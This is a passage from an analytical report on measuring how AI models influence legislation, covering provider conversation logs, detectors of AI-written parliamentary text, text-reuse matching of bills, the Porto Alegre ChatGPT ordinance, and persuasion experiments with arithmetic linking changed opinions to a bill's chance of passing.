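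The AI's estimated effect is the difference between two forecasts, so their errors can add up. The invented bill is forecast to have a 45 per cent chance of passing with the AI's usual answers and a 30 per cent chance without them, which puts the effect at 15 points. If each forecast could be wrong by 10 points in either direction, the true effect could be anywhere from minus 5 to 35 points.

A more ambitious estimator might simulate the whole legislature, once with the AI's advice and once without. Le and colleagues built simulations in which models play governments, companies and other interested parties, and try to persuade each other. In one about US controls on chip exports, persuasion changed a party's position once in 370 attempts when one model played all the parts, and 13 times in 390 with another. These low rates, which would put the influence of almost any advice near zero, may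 come from the set-up. When the simulated parties could form coalitions, none of the 77 they formed joined American and Chinese members, but 37 of 72 did when the instructions required each party to include a rival. An influence estimate from a simulation could depend just as heavily on the prompt.

### What a log would need to contain

A model's judgement therefore cannot replace records. A log useful for this estimate would have an entry for each conversation about law or policy, with the following fields.

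| Field | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Groups conversations that share a slant, and allows comparison with earlier versions | Providers also change the standing instructions that go with every message |
| Time | Shows whether the advice came before the draft, the amendment or the vote | Few |
| Jurisdiction | Links the conversation to a legislature | People ask about other places' laws, as Priestley did in Vermont |
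| User's role, if known | Separates a committee aide from a student with the same question | Users seldom state it, and some may lie |
| Bill or legal topic | Links the conversation to a statute or a failed bill | Users may not name the bill, as with Flood's question about who was buying homes |
| User's earlier position | Separates persuasion from help with a settled aim | The provider can only infer it from the opening messages |
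| Output | Allows comparison with the enacted text, and a check for slant | It may reveal confidential plans |
| Copying or action | Shows whether the advice left the conversation | Most uses of advice leave no electronic trace |
| Refusals | Shows who went without the model's help | The user may have gone to a rival model |

If an aide already wants to narrow the reporting duty and the model gives them a well-drafted clause, the model may have affected the law's wording but not its direction. Someone who read only the output, without knowing the aide's earlier position, could mistake this for persuasion. A provider could ask users for their opinion before answering, but many would resent the question, and it might change what they think.

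If a model drafts amendments for one side of a debate and refuses to do so for the other, its refusals are part of its influence on the debate. Refusals also give some evidence of what people do without the model's help, but that evidence is biased because people whose requests a model refuses probably differ from those it helps.

No provider can record the whole route from the output to the law. An interface can record a click on the copy button, but not a staffer reading the advice and rewriting it in her own words. A company also cannot find out that a voter repeated a chatbot's argument to a neighbour, who put it to a legislator at a public meeting. If an aide gets a clause from one chatbot and has another polish it, each provider holds only part of the record. An estimator could interview the aide, but the aide may not remember where the idea came from.

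### What providers and governments record now

Providers already store many conversations, but their published methods for studying them are meant to describe overall use and hide individuals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups conversations with similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

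Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for misuse in conversations about American politics. The company's policies forbade using Claude for campaigning and lobbying, and most of the election-related activity it removed involved campaign tasks. So Clio could, in principle, show that thousands of people were asking about a reporting duty and what help they wanted.

Clio would be much less useful for finding the one aide whose conversation mattered. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it misses rare events and covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards. It does not support analysis by geography, so it could not assign conversations to states. Its privacy rules also protect small organisations, such as a 15-person business, and many legislators' offices are about that size.

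Anthropic relaxes some of these protections when it investigates abuse. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A more detailed log of political conversations is therefore technically possible, and the main obstacle is policy.

OpenAI's research has similar gaps. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details and models sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read any of them. None of the 24 topic categories is for law or politics. The models read at most 5,000 characters of each message, so they would miss most of a long bill pasted into one. The researchers could also relate usage to occupation for about 130,000 users, but only in groups of at least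 100 people, so the members of the 40-seat chamber would never appear as their own group.

Both studies of ordinary use leave out business customers, and OpenAI's also leaves out deleted conversations and people who had opted out of letting the company train on their messages. A legislature or lobbying firm is likely to have a business account, so the studies probably miss its conversations. Some organisations also sign a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Anthropic excludes these organisations even from its safety investigations. Confidentiality is a good reason to sign such an agreement, but it means that some of the conversations closest to legislation may leave no record with the provider.

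The law does not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to help judges interpret the law or to influence how people vote, but not systems that help legislators write laws, so an ordinary chatbot in a parliamentary office would normally fall outside the duty. The duty has also not begun to apply, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Six months would in any case be too short, because a legislature may take up to two years to adjourn, and until then nobody can be sure that a pending bill has failed.

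Public bodies can also keep records of their AI conversations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to official information in the UK, announced guidance on AI in May 2026 (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*). According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, prompts that officials write for work, and the answers, fall under freedom of information law if the authority holds a record of them. The ICO says officials should move this material from the chatbot into the authority's records system and set a suitable retention period. This would preserve conversations that a provider deletes, but it would miss many of the legislators who matter most here. The UK's Freedom of Information Act does not cover individual members of Parliament, and the American one does not apply to Congress.

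### A minister's ChatGPT history

The clearest public example of such a record concerns Peter Kyle, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2025 he told PoliticsHome that he often used ChatGPT to learn about innovations. Someone then asked his department for his entire chat history, and the department refused. Its response, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), explains that a ChatGPT export contains a readable record of the chats, a data file about the user's interactions, and any attachments. Kyle's export mixed private and official use, and freedom of information law covered only the official part. The department calculated that converting the data file and picking out the official material would exceed the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours' work. It suggested requesting a plain-text copy of the official exchanges instead.

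The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and he asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". His one policy question was why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested awareness campaigns, grants, subsidies and training programmes.

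This proves exposure, which an estimator usually cannot establish. A minister with power over AI policy asked a model about that policy and received specific proposals, and anyone can compare their wording with what the government did next. But the release gives no dates or model version, so nobody can use it to establish whether the exchange came before a particular decision or to put the question to the same version again. The data file, which the department did not release, might have included some of this information. The release also doesn't show what Kyle already thought or what he did with the answer. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely received from officials.

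Suppose the department had announced grants for small firms adopting AI a month after the exchange. The timing alone would not show that ChatGPT had influenced the decision, because grants and training are the usual suggestions for this kind of problem, and officials, business groups or a rival chatbot would probably have made them too. As with Ann and her medicine, the record would be better at ruling influence out than at establishing it. To rule it out, an estimator would need the missing date, to show that the department had settled on the grants before Kyle asked.

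The release covers only exchanges that the department judged to be official, so the absence of any question about a bill does not prove that Kyle never asked one.

### Whether anyone should keep such a log

The argument for logging is that the evidence cannot be recreated. If nobody records that a model suggested the same exemption to several hundred people, neither the provider nor outside auditors can later reliably establish how many heard it or when. The provider could also claim that the model's influence was negligible, and nobody could check. Good records can also clear an AI, as the date on Kyle's exchange might have done.

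The objection is that the log would record the political work of legislators and citizens. An aide's conversations may reveal which concessions a member would accept, or an amendment that opponents have not yet seen. AI providers lobby on AI legislation, so a provider could learn from its own logs what legislators were planning for its industry. A government could demand the logs. Citizens who knew that a company was labelling their conversations by bill and opinion might stop asking about politics, which would be a loss even if nobody misused the data.

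A provider could partly address this through aggregation, by publishing how many conversations in each state concerned a bill and which way the model's answers leaned, without releasing any transcript. That would be enough for much of the research on voters, where one conversation hardly ever matters. It would fail for legislators, as Clio and the OpenAI study would, because a group large enough to hide an aide is too large to show the effect of the aide's conversation. Aggregation also doesn't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of the kind Clio produces.

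Legal privilege is another possible reply. In the United States, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress, and aides acting for them, from having to answer in court for their legislative acts. It is unclear how far the clause would protect transcripts on a company's servers. A statute could protect them explicitly, as the law already protects conversations with a lawyer. That would keep the log out of court but would not stop the provider's staff from reading it.

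It might be better to divide the data. A legislature could hold the list of accounts belonging to its members and staff, the provider could hold the conversations, and both would have to approve each query. Chatterji and colleagues used a similar arrangement to study occupations. An outside vendor obtained the employment records, and the researchers could analyse them only in a "data clean room". Six coauthors and the outside partner had to approve each query, the researchers received only totals, and the vendor deleted the data afterwards. The legislature and the provider would still have to choose a minimum group size. A minimum of 100 would hide the whole 40-seat chamber, while a minimum of five might expose a single office.

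Someone has to read the transcripts of the few conversations that might have decided a vote, because totals are not enough in these cases. The transcripts would be safer with the legislator's office than with the provider, under rules about who may open them and when. But the office could delete whatever would embarrass it, including evidence that a chatbot wrote its amendment.

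## Tracing AI-written text into bills and statutes

Logs stay with the provider or the office that used the AI, but bills and statutes are public. Journalists, academics or a rival government can search them for AI-written text without asking permission, an advantage that Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) stress in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. Searchers can use a classifier, which predicts from a text's style whether a model wrote it, or text-reuse matching, which finds passages that two documents share. Matching can trace a clause from a draft through a bill to a statute, but only if someone has a copy of the draft.

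### How a classifier recognises AI-written text

Human readers usually do little better than guessing at identifying AI-written text. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for written statements to the UK Parliament and for members' proposals, called motions, in the Swedish Parliament. They needed examples of human and AI writing on the same subjects, so they started with 1,400 human texts in each language from before mid-2021, when hardly anyone in politics was using a language model. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarise each text and, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points. For half of the British examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the full text instead.

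The classifier has a weight for each word, and for each pair of neighbouring words, that occurs often enough in the examples. If a word occurs c₁ times in the AI texts and c₀ times in the human ones, its weight starts at

(c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

A word's weight starts at 1 if only the models used it, −1 if only people used it, and 0 if both used it equally. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of the text's words and word pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. The label is more reliable when the total is far from zero, and long texts are easier to classify because no single word decides the result.

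The classifier correctly labelled 95.0 per cent of the English paragraphs and 97.2 per cent of the Swedish paragraphs that it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3 per cent in Swedish. Suvanto and colleagues then applied it to 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 onwards, first to each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph. In the paragraph-by-paragraph analysis, they ignored paragraphs with weak scores and counted a text if at least one paragraph looked AI-written.

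| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% |
| UK, 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% |
| UK, 2026 (to 29 April) | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 (to 13 April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The earliest row for each country comes from before ChatGPT, so its flags are false alarms. The classifier raised one false alarm in each country when it read whole texts. The paragraph method finds texts that a model wrote only in part, but it raises more false alarms. The rate at which it flagged British texts rose between 2021 and 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. That rise amounts to about nine statements, so it may be chance, or ministers may have written about new subjects in new words. The later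 increases are much too large for either explanation to be likely. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, and found none that disclosed chatbot use.

The study shows that AI-written text is entering parliaments, but it does not show how much of that text enters the law, because neither kind of document is a bill.

### What a flag on one bill is worth

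Suppose, using invented numbers, that an estimator runs a detector over 10,000 bills, of which a model drafted 500. The detector catches 90 per cent of the AI-drafted bills (450) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,500 bills that people wrote (95). A flagged bill therefore has about an 83 per cent chance (450 in 545) of being AI-drafted.

That figure depends on how common AI drafting is and on the detector's false positive rate. If models drafted only 0.5 per cent of the bills, the same detector would flag 45 of them correctly and about 100 others wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes. If models drafted 5 per cent but the false positive rate were 6.2 per cent, as it was for single English paragraphs in the UK study, the detector would flag 450 bills correctly and 589 wrongly.

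It is easier to estimate the total than to identify the bills. Write f for the share of bills that the detector flags, d for the share of AI-drafted bills it catches and e for its false-positive rate. The share of bills that a model drafted is then

(f − e) / (d − e)

In the example, this is (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 5 per cent, which is correct. Running the detector on bills from before ChatGPT gives e. Measuring d is much harder because it requires real bills that models are known to have drafted. Researchers can generate artificial bills, but real drafters edit a model's output. In the US House, lawyers already spend time repairing AI-written drafts, and each repair may remove some of the style that a detector relies on.

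If the 545 flagged bills passed at the same rate as the AI-related federal bills mentioned earlier (14 out of 558), about 14 would become law. Two or three of those would be false alarms, and the detector could not show which. An estimator who wanted to know which statutes AI had changed would have to investigate all 14 by other means, and would still miss any AI-drafted statute that the detector had not flagged.

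### Detectors applied to governments and Congress

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese government-related sources, covering 2021 (the baseline) to April 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into sections, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the text looks AI-written. The average share of a document's text classified as AI-written was close to zero everywhere in 2021. By 2026 it had reached 5 per cent in the US sources and 7 per cent in the Chinese ones. The margins of error are wide (1 to 11 per cent for the US and 2 to 12 per cent for China), and only four of the ten sources show a statistically significant signal.

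The Federal Register, the daily journal in which US agencies publish rules, proposed rules and notices, is the source closest to law. Atkinson and O'Bryan selected 386 documents from it that mention AI or a related term, and found no sign of AI writing in them. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that loosened the rules on AI through agency drafting would probably do so in documents like these. But Pangram checked only the first 50,000 characters of each document, so 123 of them were only partly checked, and the sample for 2026 was just 86 documents. The finding also doesn't cover AI advice that agency staff put into their own words.

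The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, has one of the highest Chinese scores, 0.13. The researchers pooled eleven sections of the agency's website, including news and commentary, so the score does not show that AI is writing those rules. One document that Pangram flagged in full is an essay praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors.

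Pangram partly funded the study, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that there is little independent evidence of how well its detector works on Chinese text. They would treat a rising score as a reason to investigate a source through interviews or procurement records, not as proof that any particular document contains AI-written text.

The most direct evidence on bills themselves is a blog post, Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, which ran Pangram on the Congressional Record and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses, the first of which began in January 2023. AI had generated 25 per cent of the documents in the Record in the most recent three months. Most of these documents were ceremonial. AI had largely written 26 per cent of the "extensions of remarks", where members insert congratulations and commentary that they never deliver aloud, but only about 3 per cent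 of floor speeches.

Decker then asked whether AI had changed what members propose. He had Claude rate texts on five scales: economic policy, social policy, spending, the scope of the federal government, and partisanship. Within both parties, AI-written text in the Record was more socially progressive than other text, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. The difference in bills was smaller and seemed to come from resolutions. He detected no change in substantive bills, and no increase in members' output once he accounted for how productive they already were. He suspects that the difference in the Record reflects the models' writing style and members' choices about which texts to hand over to AI.

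The post is preliminary, and Decker hopes to turn it into a paper. Pangram provided much of the detection for free. Decker first reported that staff carry their use of AI from office to office. He withdrew that result after finding that his method had not accounted for the general rise in AI use over time, but the result still appears in the post's introduction.

A deeper problem with the ideology scores is that an AI was measuring the influence of AI. Decker points out that Claude's ratings agree well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of the ideology of members of Congress based on their votes. This is evidence that Claude can tell a liberal from a conservative, but not that it scores AI-written and human-written bills by the same standard. If Claude shares a slant with the model that drafted a clause, it may rate the slanted clause as neutral, which would make the measured influence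 too small.

Even with perfect ratings, the five scales would barely reflect many important provisions, such as an exemption that lets automated systems delete customer records without human approval. The study also compares bills that AI wrote with bills that it did not, so it leaves out AI advice that influenced both. Decker's conclusion that AI is not yet influencing legislation therefore goes further than his data, which show only that AI-written substantive bills do not differ noticeably in ideology from the others.

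### Following a passage from draft to statute

A detector can at best show that some AI model wrote a text. Linking a clause to a particular draft requires text-reuse matching. Journalists and political scientists developed this method to trace model bills, which are templates that interest groups write for legislators to introduce.

USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic ran the largest such search, and the Center for Public Integrity published an account of the method. Reporters gathered more than 2,100 model bills and obtained nearly a million bills from state legislatures, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. To save computing time, the program compared a model bill with a state bill only if they shared a keyword such as "guns". It reduced every word to its root, so that "walked" matched "walking", and looked for strings of at least six words that appeared in both. Each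 pair with such a string received a score of up to 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words.

The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of these became law. They thought legislators had probably copied about 10,000 more that scored below 80. The count would have missed a bill that took the idea of a model bill but not its words.

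Other programs can match a clause even after an aide has changed a few words. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool from a data-science fellowship, compares more than 500,000 state bills with 2,400 pieces of model legislation. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists devised to compare molecular sequences. The algorithm adds points for matching words, subtracts points for substitutions and gaps, and returns the pair of passages with the highest total.

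In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to legislation about AI. They split 1,804 state and federal bills into sentences and compared them with three model bills, one of which the software company Workday had reportedly developed and promoted. They classed a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences, each at least ten words long, had a match of at least 80 per cent in the bill. Reporters had already linked six state bills to Workday's model. One of the six, from Connecticut, did not meet the threshold, but an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had not listed did. Which bills an interest group appears to have influenced therefore depends partly on the threshold.

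Matching has to follow passages rather than whole bills, because text from a failed bill can reappear in another one. Bills that become law in Congress often contain language from other bills, according to *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015). An earlier version of that paper, by Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed in 2010. The idea behind its requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills of 1993. An estimator who looked only at the final bill's sponsors would wrongly credit Democrats with introducing it. Similarly, a clause that a chatbot wrote for a failed bill could become law years later in a bill whose sponsor had never used a chatbot.

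### Matching against a provider's logs

Interest groups publish many of their model bills, but a chatbot's drafts stay in private conversations. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* dealt with the same obstacle by matching nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobby with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. A provider that keeps its conversations already has its own model's drafts to compare with legislation.

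An AI provider could treat each passage of legal drafting in its logs as a short piece of model legislation and search every new bill for it. A match would be better evidence than a flag from an AI-text detector, because it would rest on shared wording rather than similar style. The log would also identify the model and the date, and the user's request would show which parts of the clause the user had asked for. Since bills are public, the provider could run the search on its own servers and publish only the number of matches, but outsiders would have to trust that number.

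Many of the matches would be misleading. Aides often paste a draft into a chatbot to have it polished, so the program would have to separate the user's words from the model's. Legal language is also repetitive. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns that most opioid bills share a standard definition of opioids, which doesn't mean that one was copied from another. A model that learned from existing statutes will often reproduce them. If a clause in a new bill matches both a conversation from May and a California statute from 2018, the aide may have taken it from the model or found the statute without help.

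A clause could also match an AI model's draft because everyone was working on the same problem at the time. Research on model bills has the same weakness. LSE (2015) reports that state laws are more alike when a model bill exists on the subject, but also that the states may be following the same national agenda. The sponsor could also have received the same clause from a rival's AI model, and that exchange would appear only in the rival's logs.

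String matching also misses clauses that have been reworded. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a program trained on 4,721 human-labelled pairs of legislative passages to judge how closely two passages are related. Such a program could find a paraphrased clause. But similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording, because two drafters who want the same exemption may well write similar clauses independently.

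### The Porto Alegre ordinance

Even a definite match would show only where the words came from. Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, has a law that ChatGPT drafted, and enough is known about the law's history to compare ChatGPT's role in writing it with its role in the decision to enact it.

Residents had complained for months to Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, that the water department charged them for a new meter when thieves took the old one. In June 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a municipal law to forbid the charge, and it produced a draft in about 15 seconds, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which draws on a Washington Post report. A city council document records that the draft had eight articles and a justification, and that his office copied it unaltered into the council's system on 7 June. A length limit had cut the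 justification short. When the council's drafting section pointed this out, the office sent a replacement that ChatGPT had also written. The council approved the bill unanimously, the law took effect on 23 November, and six days later Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

He told the Associated Press that he had presented the proposal without making a single change, as Jeantet and Savarese (2023) reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*. But the council's drafters adapted the wording. Porto Alegre City Council's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023) adds the ban to a 1987 law on water and sewerage as a new Article 20-A, whereas ChatGPT had written a free-standing law. A detector searching the city's statutes would have only a short, edited provision to judge. An estimator that could compare the provision with ChatGPT's draft would have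 a better chance of tracing it.

Yet the ban shows little sign of AI influence. Rosário wanted it before he opened ChatGPT, and his prompt asked for it. Without the chatbot, he said, he would have spent days consulting his team and legal sources. He had also picked a deliberately boring subject and expected the law to pass easily, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians with Computers*, a Wall Street Journal story. He might not have got round to the bill without the experiment, but more likely the city would have had the same ban slightly later. So the probability of necessity is low, even though an AI drafted the law.

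Rosário said that ChatGPT suggested two details that had never crossed his mind: the city should have to replace a stolen meter within 30 days, and owners should not have to pay their water bills if it missed the deadline. He liked the waiver and left it in the bill "even though it wasn't mine", as quoted in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Here the model probably did change the bill's content. A classifier would flag both the ban and the waiver, since ChatGPT drafted them. Only the prompt and Rosário's own account show what he wanted and what the model suggested.

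Rosário's secrecy may have affected the outcome more than the AI's drafting did. In a longer version of the Associated Press story, published by The Independent, he says the proposal would not have reached a vote if he had revealed the AI's role.

AI-written text can also have no effect on the law. In early 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill to regulate systems like it. He said ChatGPT had supplied 70 per cent of what he needed. The bill's text disclosed ChatGPT's role. A committee later folded the bill into a new one, which had not come to a vote when Rabanos and Spaić (2026) described the case in *The Death of the Legal Author*.

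The reverse error, missing influence that leaves no text, is harder to correct because there is nothing to search for. The model that led Monique Priestley to a California statute influenced her choice of template for Vermont. A matching program would correctly trace her bill to California but would not detect the model's role. Conversations that change votes leave even less trace in the text. A chatbot that won over one member would have decided the 21–19 vote, although the statute contains none of its words.

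## Working up from single conversations to a vote

Conversations that change minds may leave no text to trace, so an estimator has to start from the conversations and work forwards to the law. This means multiplying the share of people the AI reached by the average change in their views, the share of that change that lasts, the share that reaches a legislator, and the effect on the legislator's vote. The estimator then converts changed votes into a change in the bill's chance of passing.

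Researchers have measured the change of view and its persistence in large randomised experiments, and the final step is arithmetic. An estimator mostly has to guess the other links, and the errors multiply. If each of the first five figures could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 32.

### How far a conversation moves someone

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.

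Four leading models moved people's opinions by between 8.6 and 11.8 points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the smallest effect and the March 2025 version had the largest. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the later one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the two main experiments, the models moved opinion on UK policies by 13.9 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, moved it by 8.3 points. The models' lead disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and limited the model to human typing speed and message length. The lead therefore seems to come from how much information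 a model can supply in a few minutes.

In a third experiment, the models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. If a campaign would otherwise have hired canvassers, the AI's counterfactual effect is only this difference, which is smaller than its full effect.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The models shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, is the closest to lawmaking. Voters decide ballot measures themselves, so estimating an AI's influence on the result doesn't require estimating how voters influence legislators.

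The effects fade with time. In the 2025 study of UK adults, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third left after more than a month. The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A bill can take ten months to reach a vote, so conversations early in a session may have little effect left by then.

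Ordinary chatbot use probably has smaller effects than these. Chatbots mostly answer questions, and if they help users on both sides, some of the effects cancel. The participants had also signed up for a study, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). According to both UK studies, few people would probably hold such long political conversations unpaid. The 2026 study adds that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so the number of people a model reaches, which provider logs could show, may matter more than how well it argues.

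### From a changed opinion to a legislator

The ten or so points from these experiments are points of agreement on a scale, averaged over many people, so they can't simply be added to a legislator's chance of voting yes. A person who moves ten points changes sides only by crossing the midpoint of the scale, so someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees. In the 2026 study, 48 per cent of initial opponents who talked to a model ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

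A voter who changes sides affects a bill only by acting, such as by writing to a legislator or voting differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models could get people to sign petitions and give money. However, Hackenburg and colleagues report that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change attitudes most are less effective at producing action. An estimator therefore cannot use the change in opinion to infer how many letters voters wrote.

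In their own test of behaviour, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. This suggests that the effect on legislation depends partly on how soon people act. An email that a voter sends straight after the conversation can still influence a legislator if the voter's opinion later drifts back, but a vote at the next election depends on how much of the change remains.

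The chain from conversation to vote is much shorter when a legislator or an aide talks to the model directly. It needs no letter or election, and the conversation may take place the day before the vote. But the participants in these experiments came from the general public. Legislators know more about many bills, have made public commitments, and hear from the other side. The 2026 study provides faint evidence that knowledge matters: the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures only compare models with human persuaders, however, so they do not establish how far a model would move a committee chair.

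### From changed votes to a changed result

The final link is easiest to see in the 40-seat chamber, where a bill needs 21 votes. Before the vote, 18 members are certain to vote yes and 16 are certain to vote no. The other six are undecided. Each has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, and the bill passes if at least three of them do. If p is each undecided member's chance of voting yes, the bill's chance of passing is

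P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − 15p²(1 − p)⁴

The three subtracted terms are the chances that none, one or two of the six vote yes. With p at 0.5, the bill passes with probability 0.656. The table gives the probability of passage if conversations with AI raise p by 1, 3 or 10 percentage points. Its last two columns give the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a bill that passed would have failed without AI, assuming that AI never changes a yes vote to a no.

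| Each undecided member's chance of voting yes | Bill's chance of passing | Increase due to AI | Probability of necessity | Probability of necessity if the tally was 21–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no AI) | 65.6% | | | |
| 51% | 67.5% | 1.9 points | 3% | 6% |
| 53% | 71.1% | 5.4 points | 8% | 16% |
| 60% | 82.1% | 16.5 points | 20% | 42% |

If AI raises each member's chance of voting yes by one percentage point, the bill's chance of passing rises by nearly two points, because any of the six might cast the deciding vote. Yet even with a ten-point effect on each member, a bill that passed had an 80 per cent chance of passing anyway. The probability of necessity is the chance that a bill that passed would have failed without AI. An estimator who knows only that this bill passed cannot put that probability above 34 per cent, because even if AI had made all six members certain to vote yes,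 the bill would still have had a 65.6 per cent chance without it.

If we also know that the bill passed 21 to 19, we can tell that exactly three of the six voted yes and that the bill needed all three votes. In the bottom row, AI accounts for 10 of the 60 percentage points in each member's probability of voting yes, so each of the three yes votes has a one-in-six chance of being due to AI. The chance that at least one of them is due to AI is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42 per cent.

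These figures treat the six members as responding independently. If all six rely on one model that gives them the same argument, they may respond together. In the ten-point case, each member who would have voted no has a one-in-five chance of being won over. Suppose instead that the argument has a one-in-five chance of winning over all such members, and otherwise wins over none. Each member's chance of voting yes is still 60 per cent, but the bill's chance of passing is different. The second row below is for a less popular bill, with 15 certain supporters and 19 certain opponents, which needs all six undecided votes.

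| Bill | Chance without AI | Members respond separately | Members respond together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs three of the six | 65.6% | 82.1% | 72.5% |
| Needs all six | 1.6% | 4.7% | 21.3% |

For the popular bill, responding together more than halves the AI's effect, because votes beyond those the bill needs don't change the result. For the unpopular bill, responding together raises the effect from 3 points to nearly 20, and the probability of necessity from 67 to 93 per cent. A shared model therefore has the most influence where a bill needs several unlikely votes at once. Responding together can also reverse what the tally implies about the AI's effect. If the members respond together and the popular bill passes 21 to 19, the AI had no effect on the result, since a successful argument would have won over all six.

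An experiment that reports only the average effect on each person cannot tell an estimator which column to use.

A rough calculation for the voter route puts the links together. Assume that a tenth of the voters in each undecided member's district discuss the bill with a chatbot that favours it, that half of the change in district opinion gets through to the member, and that each point that gets through adds one point to the member's chance of voting yes. All three figures are invented. The measured effect after ten months is 1.9 points, and near p = 0.5 each point per member adds about 1.9 points to the bill's chance. The bill's chance of passing then rises by

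0.1 × 1.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 1.9 ≈ 0.2 points

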